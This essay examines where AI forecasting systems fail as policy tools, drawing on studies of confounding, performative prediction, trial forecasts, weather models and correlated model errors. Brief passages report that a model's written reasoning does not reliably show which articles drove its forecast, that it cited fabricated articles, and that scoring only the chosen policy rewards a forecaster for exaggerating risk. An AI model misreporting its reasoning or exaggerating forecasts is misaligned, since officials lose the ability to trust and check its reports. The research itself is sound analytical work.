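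Checking that the forecasts agree with each other doesn't reveal this problem. In *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the forecasting company FutureSearch describes its own product as forecasting both branches together to keep them coherent. Coherence requires the overall chance to equal the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each branch is. The misleading pair meets this requirement, since 0.5 × 52% + 0.5 × 28% = 40%.

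Officials face the same difficulty with actual policies. In 2017 New Jersey moved to replace judges' discretion over whom to jail before trial with a computed risk score, and Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%. They also warn that such scores are often introduced alongside other reforms, especially by prosecutors, so it is hard to separate their effects. A forecaster might correctly predict that detention will fall in states that adopt a score, but a state that adopted one and changed nothing else might see a much smaller drop.

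### Adding more variables

Forecasting experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted suggested building a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. In the election example, an AI forecaster would give separate forecasts for a good and a bad economy, which come out at 20% and 70% whoever wins. It would then weight them by how common each economy is overall (60% and 40%), instead of how common each is among Democratic wins. If C is the state of the economy, the general formula is:

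P(Y | do(X)) = sum over every value c of P(Y | X, C = c) × P(C = c)

Ten yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. That is too many forecasts to ask of a human team, but an AI can produce them easily. At least one company already tries something similar, though according to Astral Codex Ten there are no studies of how well it works.

The method fails if a common cause is missing from the list. Suppose the ten variables include the candidates' ages and the price of wheat, but nothing that tracks the overall economy. The false gap of 24 points would remain no matter how many combinations the system tried. Adding a rough measure of the economy, such as last year's unemployment rate, would probably remove part of the gap.

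Adding variables can also make the answer worse. If the list includes business confidence in early 2027, the system compares Democratic and Republican wins at the same level of confidence. The estimate then leaves out any harm or benefit that works through confidence. So someone has to decide which variables influence both the election and the economy, and which ones the election influences. Conditional forecasts alone can't determine this.

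The 1,024 forecasts also rest on less evidence than an official might expect from their number. The United States has held fewer than a hundred midterm elections, so most of the combinations have never occurred and the system has to reason about what would happen. Its reasoning may be good, but an official who sees that many scenarios could easily assume that nothing important is missing.

### When people adapt to the policy

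Even a correct estimate of cause and effect can become wrong once a government acts on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in 1976. A model fitted to past data reflects how households and firms behaved under past policies. Their behavior depended partly on what they expected the government to do, so a new kind of policy can change the relationships the model relies on.

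Suppose a finance ministry has records of several tax cuts that everyone expected to be permanent. Households spent 90 cents of each extra dollar within a year. The ministry now plans a one-time rebate of $1,000 per household, and its model forecasts $900 of extra spending. Households that know the money won't come again might spread it over ten years and spend only about $100 in the first year.

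The estimate of 90 cents was a true causal effect, but the model omitted how long people expected the extra income to last, which had never varied in the ministry's data. The ministry's own policy causes the distribution shift here, whereas the grid operator's decision caused it in the hospital example, so the model goes wrong exactly when the ministry relies on it.

The Czech companies that switched to euro loans fit this pattern. They were reacting to the gap between koruna and euro interest rates, which the central bank had helped widen by raising rates.

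Economists responded to Lucas by building models from assumptions about how people make decisions, so that behaviour in the model can change when policy does. These models include only the reactions their builders thought of, and the one the Czech bank used in 2022 still did not account for the euro loans. An AI forecaster might do better in some cases because it can read about what households did with earlier rebates, but it would still have to recognise that the new rebate resembles those and not the permanent cuts.

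### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change behaviour, a problem researchers call performative prediction. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic in which the government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. Many infections always occur without distancing and never occur with it.

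- If the forecast is 80%, the government acts and there are few infections.
- If the forecast is 20%, the government does nothing and there are many infections.

Every possible forecast is wrong, because none equals the chance of the outcome Y once people have reacted to it. A correct forecast F would satisfy F = P(Y | do(F)).

A correct forecast can exist if the government reacts less abruptly. Suppose higher forecasts lead to gradually stricter measures, so that the chance of many infections is 0.9 − 0.6F, where F is the forecast chance. A forecast of about 56% is then correct, since 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5625 = 0.5625. But to find that number, the modellers need to know how the government will react to their forecasts. It may also not be the best number to publish, because a higher forecast would have led to fewer infections.

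This affects how officials should judge a model afterwards. If the model forecasts a severe wave and the government prevents it, the model's record will show a large error. Officials who look only at that record might ignore the next warning, even though the first one helped prevent a wave.

Conditional forecasts partly solve the problem. In the simplified epidemic, the modellers can forecast many infections without distancing and few with it. The government can then read both and choose distancing without making the forecast wrong. Boeken and colleagues cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts global temperatures separately for several pollution scenarios.

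This works only if the forecast affects infections solely through the measures. If the forecast frightens people into staying at home, infections may stay low without any official distancing. It also fails if a hidden factor affects both the measures and the infections. For example, governments may impose distancing when officials learn privately that hospitals are filling up. Past data would then show distancing alongside high infections, which is the same as the election problem. Some Covid forecasters limited the difficulty by forecasting only a short time ahead, before new measures could have much effect.

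Nobody can directly check a forecast of what would have happened under a policy the government didn't choose. The same gap exists in other forecasting data. *CruxBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can pick informative intermediate questions, uses a forecasting platform's records, which contain the revised forecast only for the outcome that occurred.

Forecasters can also have an incentive to mislead, because nobody observes what would have happened under the policy the government rejects. Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance of many infections is 50% without measures and 5% with them. An accurate forecast then has an expected Brier score of 0.25 without measures and about 0.05 with them, where lower is better. If only the forecast for the chosen policy is scored, the forecaster gains by exaggerating the danger of doing nothing so that the government adopts measures, and the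 exaggeration is never tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules such as the Brier score can't in general guarantee correct forecasts here. One of their remedies adds the decision-maker's own payoff to the accuracy score. This result about incentives doesn't show that any current AI forecaster exaggerates in this way.

### A test in a strategy game

Unlike history, a computer game can be rerun with a different policy. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), all at FRI, the institute behind ForecastBench, used Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations compete for territory, technology and money. They stop each game at turn 60, give an AI model a written report on the state of play, and ask it about later turns, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

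Causal forecasts can be tested by copying a saved game, changing one thing and letting the copy run on. The two changes tried were switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. The original and the copy are otherwise identical at turn 60, so a hidden common cause can't have caused both the change and what follows it.

Nine models made each forecast with and without knowing about the change, and the researchers scored both forecasts against the changed game. All nine did better on average when they knew. They improved by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold, apparently in Brier points. These gains are modest, since the same models averaged between 0.220 and 0.313 on ordinary questions about the game. Some may also have been easy. In one sample game, the civilisations that had any money held between 261 and 455 gold, so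 a model could improve its forecast of next season's treasury just by adding 500.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the word "if" alone made a model's forecasts worse. In a pilot with one model, Claude Opus 4.5, they compared ordinary questions with questions containing an empty condition and questions containing the real switch to a republic. The Brier scores were 0.169 for the ordinary questions, 0.165 with the empty condition and 0.360 with the real one, which is worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% to everything would have scored. The empty condition made almost no difference, so the wording alone doesn't explain the worse score.

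These findings can fit together, because knowing about a change can improve a forecast while the change itself makes the future harder to predict. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a civilisation will have more than 25 cities:

- In the original game it does, and the forecast scores 0.09.
- In the changed game it doesn't, and the same forecast would score 0.49.
- Told about the change, the model lowers its forecast to 50% and scores 0.25.

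The model gained 0.24 by updating, but its forecast was still much less accurate than in the original game. So an official who sees an AI forecaster adjust sensibly to a proposed policy can't assume the adjusted forecast is as accurate as its ordinary ones. This may not fully explain Opus 4.5, which wasn't one of the nine models and may have adjusted in the wrong direction.

The researchers call these tests demonstrations and plan to run each game many times to reduce the effect of luck. Freeciv also leaves out an important part of policy, which is that people may change their strategy because they expect the government to behave differently, as households did in the rebate example. Its computer-controlled players can't do this because they follow fixed rules.

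Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that when FRI tested AIs on conditional questions about a year earlier, the AIs seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. There seems to be no newer FRI result, though the institute hopes to have a better measure within months. The experts the article consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. They expected gradual improvement.

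### Forecasting the results of trials

Randomised trials offer a better test with real people. Researchers assign the treatment by chance, so no common cause can affect both who receives it and the outcome, and the difference between the groups measures the treatment's effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked them to forecast the results without internet access. Nearly all the studies were randomised.

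The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers that appeared after its reported knowledge cutoff at the end of April 2026. Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the outcome varies between people. Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, or about 0.8 points on a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points. A simple benchmark, which predicts the average effect in the other papers, had a median error of 0.082 SD.

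Astra clearly did better than the benchmark, but its error of 0.053 is less impressive than it looks because most of the effects were small too. The average squared error was 0.021 for Astra, 0.035 for the benchmark and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Astra therefore cut the squared error of a no-effect forecast by a little under half. Its forecasts are probably not accurate enough for a ministry to rank two programmes whose forecast effects differ by 0.05 SD.

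The average squared error depends heavily on a few papers with large errors. Astra's figure stays between 0.018 and 0.022 when any single paper is left out, so the overall result doesn't depend on any one paper. Three papers whose plans included pilot results supplied 611 of the 862 questions. Without those papers, Astra still did better than the benchmark, by 0.023 to 0.038.

A ministry would normally start from earlier trials of the same kind of programme, and forecasts based on those trials are a tougher comparison for Astra. Vivalt approximated this approach by predicting each result in an older collection of trials from similar trials. After she adjusted for the larger effects in the older trials, this method had a squared error of 0.035. Astra's squared error was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.116), and the two methods forecast different studies.

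The sample probably also favours the AI. Vivalt's procedure produced 14,103 questions from the study plans, but only 1,459 passed the matching and quality checks. The plans were unusually detailed, and models tended to forecast studies with longer descriptions more accurately, so forecasts based on an official's one-page proposal are likely to have larger errors.

Vivalt argues that where no trial exists, an AI forecast only has to be better than a human one. That is a fair standard, and an official who rejects the forecast for being imperfect may end up with a worse guess. But her study didn't include human forecasts on the same questions, so it can't show how much better Astra's would be.

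### From a trial to a whole country

A national policy applies to everyone, so it can alter wages, prices and competition for jobs in ways that a trial involving only some people would not. A model could therefore forecast every trial perfectly and still be wrong about the national effect.

Two trials in Vivalt's wider sample of 36 papers tested help for jobseekers. Suppose coaching 1,000 jobseekers in a trial raises the share who find work from 50% to 55%, which is 50 more people. If 30 of those jobs would otherwise have gone to jobseekers who weren't coached, only 20 more people in the country have work. The trial still finds an effect of 5 percentage points, because the people who lost out are scattered across the labour market and few are in its comparison group. When the government coaches everyone, the gain may be closer to 2 points. Other policies work better at scale than in a trial.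 Unvaccinated people become safer as more of those around them get a vaccine, and a trial can miss much of that benefit.

The programme can also change as it grows. A tutoring trial that needs 50 tutors can choose good ones, but a national scheme might need 50,000 and might have to be less selective. Schools that volunteer for a trial may be better run than those that join only when the law requires it. People may also respond differently to a one-year pilot than to a permanent right, for the reasons Lucas gave. Almost none of this is visible in the trial's results, so officials can't learn much about it from a model trained on trials or from a test that scores forecasts against them.

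Vivalt's wider sample includes two studies that were not randomised, one on school phone bans and one on restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food aid. These are closer to ordinary policies, but two studies are too few to show whether the forecasts are as accurate outside trials.

In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of five platform-wide rule changes to the user-written fact-checking notes on Weibo, a Chinese social media site. One change introduced payments for approved notes. For each change, forecasters predicted whether four measures of activity would rise, fall or stay about the same over two periods, which made 40 questions in total. Astra answered 67% correctly, the other three AI models between 39% and 53%, and twelve human forecasters 50% on average. The AI models were much worse at predicting day-by-day activity. When Fan and colleagues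 used them to guide a simulation, its average correlation with actual daily activity ranged from −0.10 to 0.16.

Astra's lead is promising, but 40 questions about five rule changes are thin evidence. All five changes happened between November 2023 and October 2025, before Astra's knowledge cutoff, so its training data may include what happened next. Fan and colleagues measured each effect against a projection of the earlier trend, and they acknowledge that this can't establish what caused the difference. If a major news story led to a rush of fact-checks just as a new rule took effect, a forecaster who predicted a rise would have been marked correct even if the rule had no effect.

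## Where AI forecasting systems lose relevant factors

An AI forecaster can lose a relevant fact at any stage between the question and the final probability. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater in enough detail to see where this can happen:

- Ten separate runs of a language model each search the news and produce a probability.
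- A "supervisor", which is another language model, looks for disagreements among the ten and searches again to settle them.
- If the supervisor is highly confident in its revised forecast, the system uses that. Otherwise it uses the average of the ten.
- A formula then moves the result further from 50%.

Suppose a transport ministry asks this system whether a damaged bridge will reopen by 30 June. The company supplying steel for the repair has stopped deliveries, but only a regional trade newsletter has reported it.

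### From the question to the search

The wording of a forecasting question can leave out a relevant factor before the AI system starts searching for information. Suppose a ministry asks whether a closed bridge will be open by a given date, and the question counts the bridge as open once any traffic crosses it. Reopening a single lane for cars would make the answer yes, even if buses and fire engines still had to take the detour. A forecast of 90% could be accurate and still mislead the ministry. The output would not reveal this problem, so someone has to check that the question's criteria match the decision the ministry faces.

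Some systems then split the question into smaller ones. For the bridge, these might be whether the crew will finish on time (90%) and whether the finished bridge will pass inspection (90%), which gives 81%. If the system also included whether the steel will arrive, at 60%, the answer would be about 49%. A written list of sub-questions would at least let an engineer notice that steel was not on it. Alur and colleagues describe no separate step for splitting the question. Each run's searches depend on what it has already found, so an engineer could see the omission only in a log of the searches.

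A run may also search for the right thing and not find it, because the search tool doesn't cover the source, such as a newsletter. Missing information can make forecasts much worse. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 64 prediction-market questions that closed in August 2025. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. The sample is small, but the difference is very large. A language model's training data stop at a fixed date, so without search it lacks recent news.

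Search improved the score on ForecastBench only from 0.123 to 0.114 (lower is better). Market prices can hide the damage from a poor search, because traders have already read the news. On the benchmark's market questions, showing the price to a model that couldn't search closed about 42% of the gap between it and a model that could. The bridge forecast has no market price to make up for a missed article.

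### What a model does with the articles

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, measured how closely a small forecasting model's accuracy follows the content of the news articles it is given. The model has 8 billion parameters and doesn't search for articles itself. It answers each question with a name, such as that of a person or an organisation. When the articles mentioned the correct answer, the model was right 86% to 94% of the time, depending on the test set. When they didn't, it was right about 26% to 33% of the time.

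This is an association, so supplying the missing article wouldn't necessarily raise accuracy from 30% to 90%. Questions whose answers already appear in the news are probably easier, since reporters tend to name the favourite. The researchers used a language model to check whether the articles contained the answer, and it may have made mistakes. Some of them work for Eternis, which developed the forecasting model. Frontier models are much larger and store more facts, so they may depend less on the articles.

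Letting a model reason for longer doesn't seem to make up for missing information. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter model answer immediately and compared the results with its answers after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test. When the immediate answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the model's candidate answers, and reasoning corrected only 4% of these errors.

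The written reasoning also does not reliably show which facts affected the forecast. The researchers removed one article at a time from the small model's prompt. In 460 cases this changed the stated probability by more than five points, but in 107 of them (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs. An official who reads only the reasoning could therefore miss an article that the forecast depends on. When the researchers instead inserted a fabricated article, the model accepted it and cited it on 81% of questions. This is a serious weakness, although the citation lets an official see which article to check.

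### How ten forecasts become one

Running the model several times helps when runs miss a fact by chance. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a relevant newsletter, the chance that at least one of ten finds it is 97%. But averaging the forecasts can still give the newsletter too little weight. If three runs find it and forecast 20%, while the other seven miss it and forecast 80%, the average is 62%.

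The supervisor is meant to catch this. When some runs mention a steel problem, it can search for it and revise the forecast. On ForecastBench, the supervisor lowered the Brier score slightly, from 0.1140 for a simple average to 0.1125. A simpler version, in which a language model read the ten forecasts and gave its own number without searching again, scored 0.1168. Alur and colleagues found that such models gave too much weight to outliers. An outlying forecast is often a mistake, but sometimes it comes from the only run that found the decisive fact, so it is better to check its evidence than to follow or discard it automatically.

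If no run finds the newsletter, all ten might produce forecasts of about 80%. The supervisor then has no disagreement to investigate, and the official sees ten forecasts that seem to confirm each other.

The last step can make a shared omission more costly. It multiplies the log odds by √3:

log(final / (1 − final)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the forecast before the correction. The correction raises a forecast of 80% to 92%. If the bridge stays closed, it also raises the Brier penalty from 0.64 to about 0.84.

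Correcting the average forecast by moving it away from 50% makes sense because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, sometimes with the explanation that "unexpected things might happen". On ForecastBench, this correction improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. But staying close to 50% also made a rough allowance for omitted factors. That allowance was too large for the benchmark's questions, but it may not be too large for an unusual question about a bridge. A ministry could ask for the ten original forecasts and the uncorrected figure, which would show the split between 20% and 80% but not a fact that every run had missed.

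### When fast growth stops

A model can also have the relevant knowledge and give it too little weight. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found this when they asked language models to forecast series that grow quickly and then change course. They compared up to 30 models, ranked by an index of general capability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Each model received past values and forecast five percentiles for a future value, from the 10th to the 90th.

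One test used 50 simulated epidemics. The models received 60 steps of exponential growth but no information about the public-health intervention that later made cases fall. The more capable models tended to make worse forecasts, with a rank correlation between capability and accuracy of −0.62 (−1 would mean that every more capable model did worse). When growth was linear before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61. A sudden drop alone therefore doesn't explain the result, which seems to require accelerating growth beforehand.

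The more capable models recognised exponential growth better and projected it further. As capability increased, the 90th percentile of the forecasts rose while the 10th stayed about the same. When growth stopped, the high estimates were far above the actual values.

The same thing happened with 1,339 series of measles cases from American states between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) and worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). The measles data are more convincing than the study's tests on Covid, house prices and hyperinflation, because the researchers chose those episodes knowing that growth had ended abruptly, whereas they used every measles season with good enough data.

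A test that scores only one threshold can miss this problem completely. Suppose two models forecast weekly cases, and the actual number turns out to be 200:

| | Chance of more than 500 cases | Brier score at 500 | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 30% | 0.09 | 2,000 cases |
| Stronger model | 20% | 0.04 | 50,000 cases |

The stronger model scores better at the threshold of 500 cases, but a hospital that prepared for the model's 90th percentile would plan for 50,000. Merrill and colleagues therefore used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier penalty at every possible threshold. The stronger model still gives at least a 10% chance of exceeding 5,000, 10,000 or 40,000 cases, so its penalty keeps growing. In their tests on a strategy game, more capable models scored better at a single threshold and worse on the CRPS, even when both scores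 came from the same forecasts.

The models could often identify what might stop the growth. When asked directly about the hyperinflation episodes, they identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. Claude Opus 4.6's output on Brazilian prices in the 1980s included the possibility that a currency reform could stabilise them, but its median forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high. Naming the country and start date reversed the pattern for Covid but made no difference for hyperinflation.

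The study doesn't show that a health agency should choose a weaker model. Opus 4.6 was the newest model tested, and later ones such as GPT-6 Astra may behave differently. Most tests also gave the models only numbers, without news that might have pointed to an intervention. The higher estimates were much too high in ordinary measles seasons but closer to the truth in severe ones, so an agency more worried about running out of beds than about having empty ones might still prefer them.

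### Weather outside the training data

AI weather models can lack a factor because their training data does not include the relevant events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created such a gap deliberately in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version of the AI model FourCastNet on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015, and others on the same data with Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed, either worldwide or in one ocean basin. They then tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

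Sun and colleagues report that an AI weather model trained without any of the stronger cyclones could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. All versions of the model were about equally accurate on global weather, so an overall score would not have revealed the missing storms. The results were more promising when the training data included strong storms from another region, which suggests that a model can learn about an event that hasn't happened locally.

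The problem also occurs outside experiments. AI weather models typically learn from only about 40 years of data, Hassanzadeh says in a release published by Smart Cities Dive (2026). A given place has about an 18% chance of experiencing a once-in-200-years event in that time.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested AI and physics-based models on weather records that had occurred. The test covered thousands of record hot, cold and windy events, according to Tandon (2026) in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. The European weather centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast did better than the AI models, which underestimated how often records would occur and how extreme they would be.

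Newer research has weakened this conclusion considerably. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, point out that the earlier test used AI models that give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 60% chance of 36°C tomorrow and a 40% chance of 41°C, and the record is 40°C. The average is 38°C, so a model that predicts the average perfectly will never forecast a record. A physics-based model run once gives one possible outcome, which will sometimes be 41°C. The earlier test therefore partly measured the type of forecast each model made.

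Wessel and colleagues compared AI models with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Both produce many possible outcomes for each forecast. Three days ahead, the better AI model improved on the ensemble's Brier score for record heat by 24%. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts looked, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every outcome in the ensemble, against 9% to 17% for that AI model. A standard statistical correction reduced the ensemble's missed records to about the AI model's level, but the ensemble still scored worse overall on extremes.

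The AI advantage depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 record-breaking cases, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI models clearly performed better when the researchers used one reconstruction, but the results were mixed with the other. The AI also performed better when checked against weather station measurements, though about half of the station records were hotter than anything in its forecasts.

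One year of temperature data also can't settle whether AI models can forecast events well beyond their training data, and Wessel and colleagues don't claim otherwise. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) likewise calls this an open question.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that an AI model called FGN forecast cyclone positions better than the physics-based European ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. However, FGN tended to underestimate the strongest winds, which the ensemble forecast more accurately. An official deciding which towns to evacuate would have good reason to use FGN's forecast, but an engineer who relied on it could underestimate the wind a shelter must withstand.

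Part of the wind error probably comes from the training data. *TCBench* (2026) notes that the reconstructed weather most AI models learn from understates how intense cyclones are. A longer training record with the same bias wouldn't fix this. *TCBench* also found that most models, including physics-based ones, had little or no ability to forecast rapid intensification, but an AI model trained specifically for extremes did much better.

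### When several models miss the same thing

Asking a second model helps agencies catch an omission only if that model makes different mistakes from the first. If three models each have a 10% chance of missing a decisive factor, and they miss it independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If the three forecasts come from different companies that use the same underlying language model, the chance could be close to 10%. A finance ministry and a health ministry could then each treat the other's forecast as confirmation, and both prepare for the wrong outcome.

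*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Two related models from Meta chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly known connection, did so 99.87% of the time. These pairs are extreme, but models in general agreed substantially, and more accurate models agreed more. Using two of the best models therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

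When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can discard a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote went to a wrong answer on many of them.

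Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors. If k models have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent models would:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, slightly below the paper's figure of 1.3. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

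Models' errors can be correlated even if the models don't share an omission. If two excellent forecasters give a 20% chance to something that then happens, both are off by 80 points in the same direction, though neither may have missed anything. Errors on questions with fixed answers are better evidence of a shared omission, because they aren't affected by luck in how events turn out.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. Repeated runs of one model varied independently around the same shared error, so averaging them would remove the variation between runs but not the shared error.

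Combining models that differ from one another can improve forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that the best combinations for Metaculus questions used models that were accurate but disagreed with one another. Grok 4 was especially useful because its forecasts were less like those of other leading models. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a program that learned how to combine forecasts also tended to give more weight to models with unusual errors, and a model's individual accuracy made almost no difference to its weight. In the study of small models, however, none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat the best team made from a single model. Mixing models seems worth trying, but an agency should test whether its own mixture improves accuracy before treating agreement among the models as strong evidence.

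### People can miss the same things

Human forecasters could provide a more independent check. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a Brier score of 0.084 for the Metaculus community, against 0.161 for the best language model it tested, though Metaculus's summer 2026 results suggest this lead is out of date. People also lose their independence if they start from an AI forecast. Merrill and colleagues didn't ask people to forecast their epidemic series, so we don't know whether people would have done better there.

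People can share a large error too, as they did in forecasting AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave about 9%. Alur and colleagues mention that Google DeepMind reported a gold-medal performance in 2025. One question can't show that either group is usually wrong, but a government that consulted both would have had no warning that the result was likely.

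AI forecasters could also easily underestimate AI progress, because their training data describe older systems. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, had a knowledge cutoff of May 2024, so by mid-2025 it needed good search results to account for what newer models could do. The more capable models made the opposite error on measles, predicting that growth would last longer than it did. A government that corrected every forecast by assuming that fast growth would soon stop would have done better on most measles seasons and worse on the Olympiad.

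## How people weigh an AI forecast against what they know

An official who receives an AI forecast usually has a view already and must decide how much to change it. Research on this choice long predates AI forecasters, and most of it favours deference, meaning adopting the model's forecast instead of one's own. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a later review of 136 studies, found that formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6% to 16%.

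In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even a crude formula, which adds up the relevant factors with equal weights, can beat experienced judges. One reason is that people, unlike formulas, often give different answers when they get the same facts.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that experts who see a formula's answer and can override it in particular cases find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong changes than right ones.

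Meehl also described a case in which anyone should override a forecast. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Researchers now use the term "broken-leg case" when a rare, decisive fact missing from the model makes its forecast wrong. The broken leg is easy to check and nobody doubts what it implies, whereas most reasons for distrusting a forecast are weaker.

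Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of risk scores in criminal courts, put the difficulty into two lines:

model's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X is the recorded information, such as age and past convictions. U is relevant information that only the judge has, such as a gang tattoo. ε is noise, such as the judge's tiredness and details of the defendant's manner that predict little or nothing. A judge who feels that a case is special may be responding to U or to ε, and may not be able to tell which.

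### How much weight the model deserves

Suppose a hospital manager and a model each forecast tomorrow's emergency admissions. The manager's errors have a standard deviation of 6 patients and the model's have one of 3. Neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent. If the hospital gives the model a weight of w and the manager a weight of 1 − w, the average squared error is:

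36(1 − w)² + 9w²

The best weight on the model's forecast is w = 36/(36 + 9) = 0.8, which gives an error of 7.2, compared with 9 for the model alone and 36 for the manager alone. On an ordinary day, the manager should therefore move most of the way to the model's number.

Now the manager learns that a nearby clinic will be shut tomorrow, which will send the hospital ten extra patients. The manager adds ten to their own forecast, but the model has no information about the clinic. With a weight of 0.8 on the model, the combined forecast includes only a fifth of the manager's adjustment, so it rises by 2 and is still 8 too low.

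Permanently lowering the model's weight wouldn't help much. If closures like this happened on 5% of days, the best fixed weight would still be 0.72. The manager needs a different rule for the days when the model has missed something.

### When an override pays

One such rule is to use the model's forecast unless the manager flags the day as unusual, and then to use the manager's forecast instead. The average squared errors on flagged days are:

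| | The clinic really is shut | The flag is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 109 | 9 |
| Manager's forecast | 36 | 36 |

The 109 is the square of the ten missed patients plus the model's usual squared error of 9. Switching to the manager's forecast reduces the squared error by 73 when a flag is real and increases it by 27 when it isn't. If p is the share of flags that are real, switching lowers the average squared error when 73p > 27(1 − p), or when p is above 27%.

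That standard is hard to meet when missing factors are rare. In the earlier example, the system missed a decisive factor in ten of 1,000 cases. Suppose a manager correctly flags all ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. Only 17% of the roughly 60 flags are then real, so the manager would do better never to override. To meet the 27% standard, the manager would have to keep false alarms below 3% of the other cases. This could explain why the experts in the older studies did harm even though some of their exceptions were genuine.

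The 27% figure also holds only if a mistaken flag leaves the manager's own forecast as accurate as usual. If the manager adds ten patients for a closure that doesn't happen, the error in the last cell of the table becomes 136, and about 64% of flags would have to be real.

Adjusting the model's forecast is usually better than replacing it. If the manager thinks there is an even chance that the clinic is shut, they can add five patients to the model's number. The average squared error is 34 whether or not the clinic is shut, compared with an average of 59 if they leave the forecast alone and 36 at best if they replace it. The adjustment keeps the model's greater accuracy on everything unrelated to the clinic. But the manager has to be able to say what is missing and roughly how much it matters, so a vague sense that the day is unusual isn't enough.

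An official using an AI forecaster also has to check that the forecast leaves the fact out. Meehl's formula could not have accounted for the broken leg, but a language-model system may already have used local news about the clinic to add the ten patients. A manager who then adds another ten would count those patients twice and make a good forecast worse.

Deferring to the model can do just as much harm. If a manager has phoned the clinic and confirmed the closure, but leaves the model's forecast unchanged because models usually do better, the expected error is 109. Adjusting the forecast would have reduced it to 9.

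### Doubting the model without a missing fact

Sometimes a person can't name a fact the model has missed but doubts that it is good at this kind of question. Alexander thinks the best AI forecasters roughly match the best people, but he has this doubt about long-term questions, society-wide questions and what he calls "truly weird" events. AI forecasters have mostly been shown to be accurate on questions such as who will win an election. He asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander's own movement had put a great deal of money and effort into bringing about such a treaty, and he rejected the forecasts. He admitted that this looked bad, since he had just predicted that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters.

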